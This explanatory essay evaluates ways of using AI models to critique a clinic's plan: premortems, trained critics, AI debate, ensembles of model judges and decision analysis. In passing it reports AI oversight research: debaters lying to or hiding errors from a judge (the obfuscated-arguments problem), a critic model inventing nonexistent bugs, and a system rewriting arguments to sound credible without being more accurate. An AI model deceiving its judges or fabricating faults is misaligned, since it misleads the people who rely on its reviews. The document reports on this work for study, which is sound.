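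It is unclear how much of this applies to models. An assistant that criticises its own plan in private has no hesitant colleague to encourage, though a manager with doubts might speak up after reading the criticism. A model told to oppose a plan is also playing a role. To get closer to sincere dissent, the managers could describe the waiting times to a different model without showing it the plan, then have it argue for its own recommendation.

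### What premortems improve

The common claim that premortems yield 30% more reasons why a plan might fail is based on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, 18 years before Klein's article. As Collins explains, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, although Klein reported a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". A manager who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list 13, but the extra three could be trivial or wrong.

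Later studies have often measured confidence instead. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a drop in confidence when 53 students considered a university's response to a possible security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems had similar effects on confidence, although a sample this small could easily miss a difference. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and these ratings can't show whether either plan was good.

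A 2016 experiment, also described by Collins, comes closer to measuring the quality of the criticism. The researchers gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of experts scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also more likely to identify serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. These results are encouraging, but the experiment had at most 25 teams.

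A premortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Imagining a bad result made people less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined a good one. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results. Similarly, the clinics' managers might imagine a bad flu season or a transport strike. Either could happen, but imagining them would not lead the managers to ask whether they have misunderstood why patients wait.

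According to Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), an unsigned guide to running the exercise with an AI assistant, all the evidence for premortems comes from people working without an AI agent. The guide is not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies. But the evidence may not carry over to AI, because premortems are supposed to help partly by giving people permission to voice doubts they already have, and permission won't help an assistant that doesn't know about the unfilled cancellations.

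### Critics trained to find bugs

Models have worked as critics for several years, at first mostly on tasks where people could confirm the faults they found. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To have known mistakes to work with, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and explain each one. The contractors also compared several criticisms of the same code, and CriticGPT learned from their ratings.

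CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They were typical of the people OpenAI employed for this work, and McAleese and colleagues expect some other people could beat the model. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time.

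However, CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. The researchers could make its criticisms longer or shorter, but the longer ones contained more false faults as well as more real ones. When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited the ones they disagreed with, their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and had fewer invented faults than those of the model alone. These reviewers could check whether a supposed bug was real by running the code, which the managers can't do with their plan.

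In another test, the critic reviewed answers, mostly not code, that a person had rated "flawless" for use in training ChatGPT. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its criticism. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem was bad enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic clearly drew attention to faults that people had missed, though its criticism may also have led some reviewers to rate more harshly. In the other 76% of cases, reviewers did not confirm a serious problem.

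Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about which criticism was better when they had no known bug to look for. Anyone judging a criticism of the clinics' plan would also have no known fault to look for. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024 and may invent fewer faults, but the managers would still need a way to confirm the faults a model reports.

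### Is a lie harder to defend than to expose?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The main argument for it is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater claims that six nurses have agreed to work evenings, when only two have. It has to keep its story consistent under questioning, while its opponent only has to point to the staff files. The judge can then see who is right without knowing anything about nursing rotas.

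In an early test, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about short stories. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary, judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is evidence against the fear that skilled debaters would simply mislead people. But these were multiple-choice questions about stories the judges had not read, so a debater could win by finding the passage that settled the dispute, as the staff files would settle the one about the nurses.

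Nothing comparable settles whether longer hours will shorten the clinics' waits. One debater can argue that more sessions mean more appointments, and the other that evening sessions will attract new patients and leave the waits unchanged. Both arguments are plausible, and neither debater needs to lie. The judge has to choose the more convincing forecast, and skill in arguing helps the debater who is wrong as much as the one who is right. If both debaters are copies of the same model and wrongly believe that the clinics have too few appointments, they may never raise the mistake.

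Debaters can try to get around this by dividing a big claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. The claim about waiting times depends on whether the clinics lack appointments now, whether staff will work evenings, and whether patients will come. An honest opponent picks the weakest of these, and the debate continues on only that one.

The opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, and divides this into 100 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of the 100 claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime with a standard test. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, which could take longer than anyone has. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

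*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the problem, in which the opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to name the false one. If one of q claims is false and nobody can tell which, a sensible estimate for each is

P(claim is true) = 1 − 1/q

or 99% when there are 100 claims. Together, these estimates imply about one false claim in the set, which is enough to reject the whole argument. If the first debater hides the error again in the next round, the opponent's estimate is off by at most 1/q², or one in 10,000 in this example.

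A critic could use the same idea on a plan. If a plan depends on 20 conditions, and each has a 95% chance of holding independently of the others, there is only about a 36% chance that all 20 will hold. The critic can reasonably expect the plan to fail without knowing which condition will break. This would help the managers decide whether to go ahead, but not what to repair, and the probabilities would themselves be forecasts. The 2025 paper supports its method with a mathematical proof, but the proof concerns questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a number is prime, and doesn't provide a way to judge whether patients will come in the evening.

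### DIALECTIC and the start-ups

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of debate on decisions whose results took years to arrive. Its system helps investors decide which start-ups deserve a closer look, and uses one fairly small model, GPT-5 mini, for every role.

The system starts with four questions, about the company in general, its team, its product and its market. It breaks these into smaller questions and answers them from company records and web searches. It then writes arguments for and against investing. A critic attacks each argument, an evaluator scores it on 14 criteria, and another step rewrites it to raise its score. Only the highest-scoring arguments survive to the end, when the system calculates

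decision score = S₊ − S₋ + τ

where S₊ and S₋ are the total scores of the surviving arguments for and against, and τ is an adjustment for how cautious the investor wants to be. Suppose the arguments for investing total 210 and those against total 200. With τ set to zero, the score is 10 and the system recommends investing. A cautious investor who sets τ to −15 gets a score of −5, and the system recommends against it.

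Bae and colleagues ran the system on 259 European start-ups that five investment funds were watching in 2021. They counted a start-up as successful if, by September 2025, it had raised a series A (a further large round of funding) or a later round. By this standard, 25% succeeded. They used half of the start-ups to choose the system's settings and the other half to test it.

The paper concludes that DIALECTIC matches human investors on precision, the share of chosen companies that succeed. But the funds had invested in only six of the 259 companies, and two of those six succeeded. One more or one fewer success among the six would have moved their precision from 33% to 50% or 17%, so almost any system could have matched it.

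A better measure is how well DIALECTIC ranked the companies. Bae and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as an investor works down the ranking. DIALECTIC scored 0.2422 on the test half. A random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of companies that succeeded, so the test provides no evidence that the debate could identify the companies that would succeed.

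The system did better on the first half of the data, which the researchers had used to choose its settings. There, two rounds of criticism and rewriting gave better predictions than none, but from the third round the predictions got worse. The evaluator's scores for the quality of the arguments rose throughout. The rise and fall in accuracy may have been luck, given how poorly the system did on the test half. Even so, the higher scores did not come with better predictions of which companies would succeed.

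The design helps explain this. Several of the 14 criteria concern whether an argument's premises are believable and support its conclusion, but another concerns whether the argument makes its author appear credible and trustworthy to investors. The rewriting step is meant to raise the score, so it can make a weak argument sound better. The debate also relies on facts the system gathered beforehand, so the critic can't look up anything new about a company.

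DIALECTIC is just one system with a small model, and predicting start-up success is very hard for anyone. The model may also have had information about how some of the companies turned out, which should have improved its results. Two of the funds that employ members of the team paid for the research.

### Objections on demand

A critic comments on the text it is given. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the code, which makes its comments easy to follow. But the clinics' plan doesn't mention text reminders or telephone consultations, so a critic has nothing to quote about them. A debate between longer hours and a new booking system leaves them out too, because each debater defends its own option. The managers could ask the critic to name missing options, but those would be new plans, which would also need checking.

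A critic that must find faults will find them in good plans too. Suppose that 60 of every 100 plans are bad, and that the critic reports a serious fault in 95% of the bad plans and 85% of the good ones. It then reports serious faults in 57 bad plans and 34 good ones, so a plan with a reported fault is bad 63% of the time, barely more than the 60% for all plans. The managers would learn more from a critic that was free to approve plans and rarely objected to good ones. Several critics may produce a fuller list of faults, but they won't help separate good plans from bad ones if they all object to everything.

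Criticism can also do harm when it is persuasive but wrong. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The clinics' managers might drop a good plan because the critic vividly described a staffing crisis, or keep a bad one because the assistant had a fluent answer to every objection.

Even a correct objection is useless if nobody acts on it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied responded to serious criticism by adding caveats but kept the same approach. The students who assessed the lockdown plan regained confidence after writing down solutions, before anyone had tried them. The Product on Purpose guide sensibly suggests giving each likely cause of failure a warning sign, a response, a person responsible and a condition for stopping the project. This at least commits the planner to act if the warning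 sign appears.

### Assumptions that someone can check

A critic that can't predict whether a plan will work can still find an assumption that someone can check today. Collins retells two of Klein's examples of successful premortems. In a military project, a previously silent team member pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. In another organisation, a team realised during a premortem that it had too little time to prepare its business case before a company review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute opening meeting. Both teams could check the objection immediately, the first by running the software on a field laptop and the second by looking at a calendar. Klein invented the technique and chose examples in which it worked, so these examples don't show how often it works.

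In the laptop example, someone in the room already knew the fact. A model criticising the clinics' plan may have no information about how the booking system handles cancellations, but it only has to identify the plan's assumption that the clinics are short of appointments, and the number that would show whether this is true. The managers can help by instructing the critic to include, with each objection, what evidence would prove it wrong and who has that evidence. They can then set aside objections that no available evidence could confirm or refute, though some of those may still be right.

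Suppose the evening sessions would add 200 appointments a month. Prompted by a question from the critic, a receptionist looks up how many cancelled appointments went unfilled last month and finds 250. The managers now know, before hiring anyone, that the clinics already waste more appointments than the plan would add, though the critic has not shown that the booking system would work.

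## How much do several reviews add to one?

The critic's question led a receptionist to the unfilled cancellations. Suppose the managers had instead asked nine models to review the plan and followed the majority. Nine reviews cost little more than one, and some models might catch mistakes that others miss. The benefit of the extra eight depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Votes and averages

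The usual argument for asking many reviewers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they all vote independently, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p,

P(majority is right) = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k above n/2

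where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

The theorem also implies that when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer. If each reviewer is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. This matters for the clinics because a model can be right about most plans and still be likely to get this one wrong. If most models assume that long waits mean too few appointments, adding reviewers makes a wrong majority more likely.

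Averaging estimates has the same weakness. Suppose patients would fill only 90 of the 200 extra evening appointments each month, and three reviewers predict 170, 150 and 130. They share the wrong explanation for the waits, which adds 60 to each estimate, and their individual errors are +20, 0 and −20. The average is 150, because the individual errors cancel out but the shared error of 60 remains. A hundred more reviewers with the same belief would not reduce it.

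Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error remains in a simple model of shared mistakes. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, combined in the best possible way, the chance of a wrong verdict is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where a is each reviewer's accuracy, ρ is the share of the variation behind their errors that comes from a common cause, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the verdict is still wrong 23% of the time, compared with 30% for one reviewer.

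### Nine judges

Mistakes that different reviewers make on the same cases are called correlated errors. The correlation r is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. If each reviewer's errors have variance σ², the average of n reviews has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Fully independent reviews would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviews, which is how many independent reviews would carry as much information as the ones actually obtained:

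effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

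9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Five of these models would be worth about 1.96 independent reviews. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The formula assumes that all pairs of reviewers are about equally correlated, but a method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

Kohli also tested the nine models on three other sets of 1,000 questions. The table's prediction for independent judges accounts for each model's typical errors. In the three sets with a hundred human labels per item, it also accounts for how much people disagreed about each item.

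| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Same task, other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the better of two hypotheses | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge beat the majority vote on three tasks and nearly tied with it on the fourth. In the main test, all nine models were wrong about the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped, and removing any one of six models made the majority vote more accurate.

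Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the most common label may not have been wrong. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on the last task, where the answers were definite.

### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Several of Kohli's models are now old, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that better models share more mistakes. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. The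 pattern was similar in a second collection of 349 models.

Part of this may be because accurate models miss only the hardest questions, which often have one particularly tempting wrong answer, and because some of the official answers are wrong. Whatever the cause, a second strong model gives less protection than its accuracy suggests. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated weaker ones because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer from another company could likewise approve a mistake in the clinics' plan because it would have made the same one.

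Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence that the group "knows" far more than its majority vote shows. This figure shows very little, because 15 models guessing independently and at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The majority vote also did better than the comparison with the best model implies. The 15 models averaged about 74.6% accuracy, and the majority vote beat 11 of them.

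### Do the same limits apply to plans?

All these tasks have known answers, so applying the results to plans is an inference. Nobody can calculate r for reviews of the clinics' plan, because that requires knowing which reviews were wrong.

The correlation could be lower for plans, since each reviewer of a long document may notice something different. It could also be higher, because the reviewers all read the same text and none of them can see the booking records. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which models, even from different families, gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Nine model reviews of a plan are probably worth far fewer than nine independent ones, but we can't assume they are worth exactly two.

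Forecasts are closer to plans, and models' errors on them look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. At that correlation, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The comparison with people is rough, because yes-or-no questions can produce high correlations on their own. For example, two forecasters who always say about 50% will both miss by about half, in the same direction, on every question.

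### When pooling forecasts helps

With squared error as the measure, an average forecast is never worse than its typical member. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the standard identity:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is each forecast, p̄ is their average, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three reviewers put the chance that waits will fall at 90%, 60% and 30%, and waits do fall. The average forecast is 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. The reviewers' own squared errors average 0.22, and their disagreement accounts for the difference of 0.06. But the reviewer who said 90% had a squared error of only 0.01, much lower than that of the average forecast.

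In the Kickstarter tournament, models and people predicted which projects would raise the most money. Csaszar and colleagues combined the predictions in several ways, but here too the combinations rarely beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which had a rank correlation of 0.74. Combining the top three models lowered the correlation to about 0.69, and combining Gemini with the best investor lowered it to 0.67. The only pair that beat Gemini was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.77, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

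Other studies are more favourable to pooling. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared a group of 12 models with a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions about future events. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models' median forecast scored 0.20 and the people's 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions the test could have missed a fairly large one. The comparison with people also doesn't show whether the group of models beat its best member.

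Aitchison and colleagues tested pooling more directly, on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, taking at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar predictions and could replace each other.

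The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, chose this combination after they knew the answers, so a forecaster choosing in advance would probably gain less. They also give no margins of error.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) avoided that problem by setting the weights on 160 older questions and testing them on 94 newer ones, whose answers no model could have seen in training. The 15 models had no internet access. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. The best weighted combination scored 0.241, better than every individual model but only slightly better than always saying 50%.

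The weights depended more on how much a model's errors differed from the other models' errors than on how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. This can work when a model's mistakes are predictable, but learning the pattern requires many past answers. The weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on a minority of them.

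### Choosing the best reviewer in advance

If one model is better than the group, the managers might prefer to ask only that model, but they would have to know which one it is. The researchers found out by looking at the answers. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second, although the task was the same.

A model's past ranking moderately predicts its ranking on new tasks. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated their tournament with new projects, the models' two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. In Douven's study, the correlation between the rankings on all the original questions and on the 94 newer ones was 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some models had probably seen the answers to the older questions, so their earlier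 scores exaggerated their skill.

Rankings can be much more stable within one subject. In the Colombian law test, the models' ranking on multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on written answers. Testing models on past clinic decisions with known results might therefore identify a good reviewer for the next decision, but the managers don't have a set of such decisions.

If the managers don't know which model is best at this kind of question, using several strong models is a sensible precaution. The group may do worse than the best model alone, but the managers avoid depending on one that happens to be poor at such questions. Adding weak models just to enlarge the group will probably make the result worse, unless someone has the records needed to weight them properly.

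### Making reviews more independent

Asking the same model again helps least, because its second answer usually resembles its first. Rewording the request doesn't help much either. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the answer options, the effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the models reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94.

Different models are a better choice, and they also reduce the problem of a model favouring its own output. But models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Aitchison and colleagues found Grok 4 useful because they had measured how its predictions differed from those of the other models. The managers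 could similarly give several models forecasting questions that will have answers within weeks, then choose accurate models that tend to miss different questions.

Giving reviewers different information addresses a cause of error that changing the model can't. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), agents that receive different parts of the evidence are less likely to follow one another than agents that all see the same evidence. One reviewer of the clinics' plan could receive the booking records, another the staff files and a third the patients' complaints.

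A majority vote would then be a poor way to combine their conclusions, because only one reviewer would see the 250 unfilled cancellations and the other two could outvote it. The reviewers should report what they found, and someone should then judge the whole plan using all their findings. Otherwise each reviewer might approve its own part while nobody considers how the parts fit together.

The managers could also keep each reviewer from seeing the others' first opinions until all of them have written their own. This stops one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the rest, but it can't remove a mistake they already share. Kohli's nine models never saw each other's answers and still made the same errors. Discussion after the first opinions may be worthwhile if the reviewers are different models. The survey reports that discussion improved forecasts in mixed groups but not in groups of copies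 of one model.

Reviewers can also answer different questions. One who hasn't seen the plan could explain why patients wait, another could estimate how many evening appointments patients will fill, and a third could look for options that the plan leaves out. Their answers are less likely to repeat the same approval, and a mismatch can expose a bad assumption. If the first reviewer blames the booking system, for instance, the plan may be wrong to focus on opening hours. This arrangement is promising mainly because it covers more of the plan, but none of the studies of shared errors tested it.

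People's mistakes are probably less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for nine models. The estimate favors people because the correct answer was whatever most of them had chosen, so a mistake shared by the majority didn't count as one. The managers may also share a mistaken belief, especially if they have all discussed the plan. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor with the best model made the predictions worse, so adding a different opinion doesn't always help. A receptionist who knows what happens to cancelled appointments adds more than another vote would, because none of the models have that information.

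### What disagreement can reveal

In Kohli's main test, the majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning that a question needs more attention, and the managers can see it without knowing the correct answer.

Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Nine approvals of the clinics' plan would mean that it has no fault most of these models would notice. If none of them had seen the booking records, their agreement would be almost no evidence about the unfilled cancellations.

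Disagreement among reviewers also doesn't show which one is right. The lone objector may have found a serious fault or misread the plan. Two reviewers may also agree on every fact but reach different conclusions because one gives the most weight to waiting times and the other to staff exhaustion. More votes won't settle that difference, since the managers have to decide which matters more to them.

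When the disagreement is about facts, the managers can ask each reviewer for the assumption behind its answer. Suppose one forecasts that patients will fill 180 of the 200 evening appointments and another forecasts 80. The average, 130, matches neither forecast and hides the reason for the gap. The higher forecast may be based on the assumption that patients can't come during the day, and the lower one on the assumption that they would take cancelled daytime appointments if offered them. The managers can then telephone 30 patients on the waiting list and ask whether they would take one.

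## What does structured decision analysis add?

Telephoning patients would help the managers estimate how many evening appointments they could fill, but not decide whether that number justifies longer hours. Structured decision analysis is a way to work this out on paper. The managers state their aims, list the options and name what they are unsure about. They then estimate how likely each result is and what it would be worth, compare the options, and test whether the answer would change if their estimates were wrong.

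### The clinics' choice in numbers

The managers want shorter waits, but they also want to avoid exhausting their staff or running out of money. To compare options on one scale, they have to decide how much each goal is worth to them, for example how many dollars they would give to shorten the wait by a week. Suppose they compare longer hours with the booking system this way, and they are mainly unsure whether the booking system will work.

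The figures in this example are invented. The clinics gain $900,000 after costs if the booking system works and lose $300,000 if it doesn't. The managers think the two results are equally likely. Longer hours would gain the clinics $200,000 for certain.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

where each v is the value of a result and each p is its probability. For the booking system, this is 0.5 × $900,000 − 0.5 × $300,000, or $300,000. Longer hours are worth $200,000, so the booking system comes out ahead.

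The $300,000 gain from the booking system is an average over many such choices. The clinics are choosing only once, and will gain or lose some other amount. If a loss of $300,000 might force a clinic to close, the managers should count it as worse than the dollar figure suggests. Economists call a value adjusted in this way a utility. If the managers count every dollar lost as two, the booking system is worth only $150,000 to them, and longer hours become the better choice.

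To test the result, the managers can change one number at a time until the choice flips. The two options are equally good when

900,000p − 300,000(1 − p) = 200,000

which gives a probability p of about 0.42. The managers therefore don't need to know whether the chance of success is 50% or 70%, only whether it is above 42%. With the chance at 50%, the choice would also flip if the possible gain fell below $700,000 or the possible loss rose above $500,000.

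### What a pilot is worth

The managers could try the booking system at one site first, for $40,000. Suppose this pilot's result is correct 80% of the time, whether or not the system would work everywhere. In 100 such situations, the system would work in 50, and the pilot would be encouraging in 40 of those. The pilot would also be encouraging in ten of the 50 where the system would fail. The system would therefore work in 40 of the 50 situations with an encouraging pilot, or 80%.

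The table compares this pilot with one that is right only 60% of the time. Each result is equally likely.

| Pilot | Result | Chance the system works | Expected value of the system | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Encouraging | 80% | $660,000 | Booking system |
| Right 80% of the time | Discouraging | 20% | −$60,000 | Longer hours ($200,000) |
| Right 60% of the time | Encouraging | 60% | $420,000 | Booking system |
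| Right 60% of the time | Discouraging | 40% | $180,000 | Longer hours ($200,000) |

With the better pilot, the managers would make $660,000 half the time and $200,000 the other half, an average of $430,000. That is $130,000 more than they could expect by choosing now. This difference is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. After paying for the pilot, they are still $90,000 ahead on average. The weaker pilot adds only $10,000, so it isn't worth buying.

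A $40,000 pilot pays for itself only if its result is correct at least 65% of the time. A pilot that is correct 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a discouraging result, the booking system would have a 45% chance of success and the managers would still choose it.

Likewise, a review of the plan is worth paying for only if it can change the choice, which a reviewer who approves everything can't do. Even a lenient reviewer can be useful. Suppose one approves 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, like the checker in the earlier example. Its verdict on the booking system would be worth $65,000, because a rejection would lower the estimated chance of success to 20% and lead the managers to choose longer hours instead. An approval wouldn't change their choice.

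These calculations assume that the managers know how often the pilot or reviewer is right, which they don't when the reviewer is a model checking an open-ended plan. The calculations also leave out the cost of waiting for the pilot. But the managers still know that they should never pay more than $250,000 to find out whether the booking system works, because that is what a perfect test would be worth.

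### Starting from past cases

The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of success, which someone has to estimate. The assistant would probably estimate it from the details of the plan, an approach the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. In 1979, they recommended an outside view, which starts from the results of a reference class of comparable past cases.

Suppose the managers find 20 similar clinics that replaced their booking systems, and the change worked at eight of them. Their starting estimate would be 40%, just below the 42% threshold, so longer hours would be the better choice. But 20 cases are too few to show whether the true chance of success is above or below that threshold.

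Planners mostly use reference classes to correct budgets. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method and cites average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects, 73% for information technology and 157% for the Olympic Games. If the clinics' figures include $200,000 for the booking system, a 73% overrun would add $146,000 to the cost whether or not the system worked. The system's expected value would fall to $154,000, below that of longer hours.

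However, the average may be a poor guide to one small project. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that when overruns within a class vary widely, the average can differ greatly from the typical overrun for a particular kind of project. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimate less reliable.

Most of the evidence on cost forecasts is favourable. In a study of 420 public building projects in Turkey, reference classes improved the forecasts, particularly before the design was complete. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method beat two common alternatives at forecasting both cost and time. But according to Cantarelli and colleagues, the study used data from a single construction project, and the method did better only when the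 past projects were similar enough to the new one.

A better cost forecast doesn't always lead to better choices. One study in the review applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have prevented some bad projects but also rejected some good ones, and overall it did not improve the projects' economic performance. Sponsors who know a correction is coming can also manipulate the method by submitting a lower initial estimate.

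Some governments have adopted the method anyway. Britain requires it for the cost estimates of new government-sponsored transport projects, and the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes work to add more past cases to each class. A 2017 review cited by Cantarelli and colleagues found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. The clinics have no collection of past cases, but the assistant could help by searching for comparable clinics, including ones where the change failed.

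### Separate scores, then a judgment

Even with good numbers, people may decide early which option they prefer and interpret everything else in its favour. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to delay that preference, and describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review).

The decision-makers first agree on a handful of relevant questions. They score each one separately, using only the evidence on that question, and discuss the overall decision only after seeing all the scores. They start with any question that could rule the option out by itself, and can stop if it does. For the clinics' plan, the first question might be whether the clinics are short of appointments at all. Other people could score staffing, cost and patient demand without knowing that answer or which option the assistant had recommended.

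Kahneman tried an early version in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit a single overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. He had them score six traits separately, such as punctuality and sociability, and the average predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

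Later research on hiring also favours structure. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Results varied widely between settings, though. The paper estimates that even structured interviews would have a correlation below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

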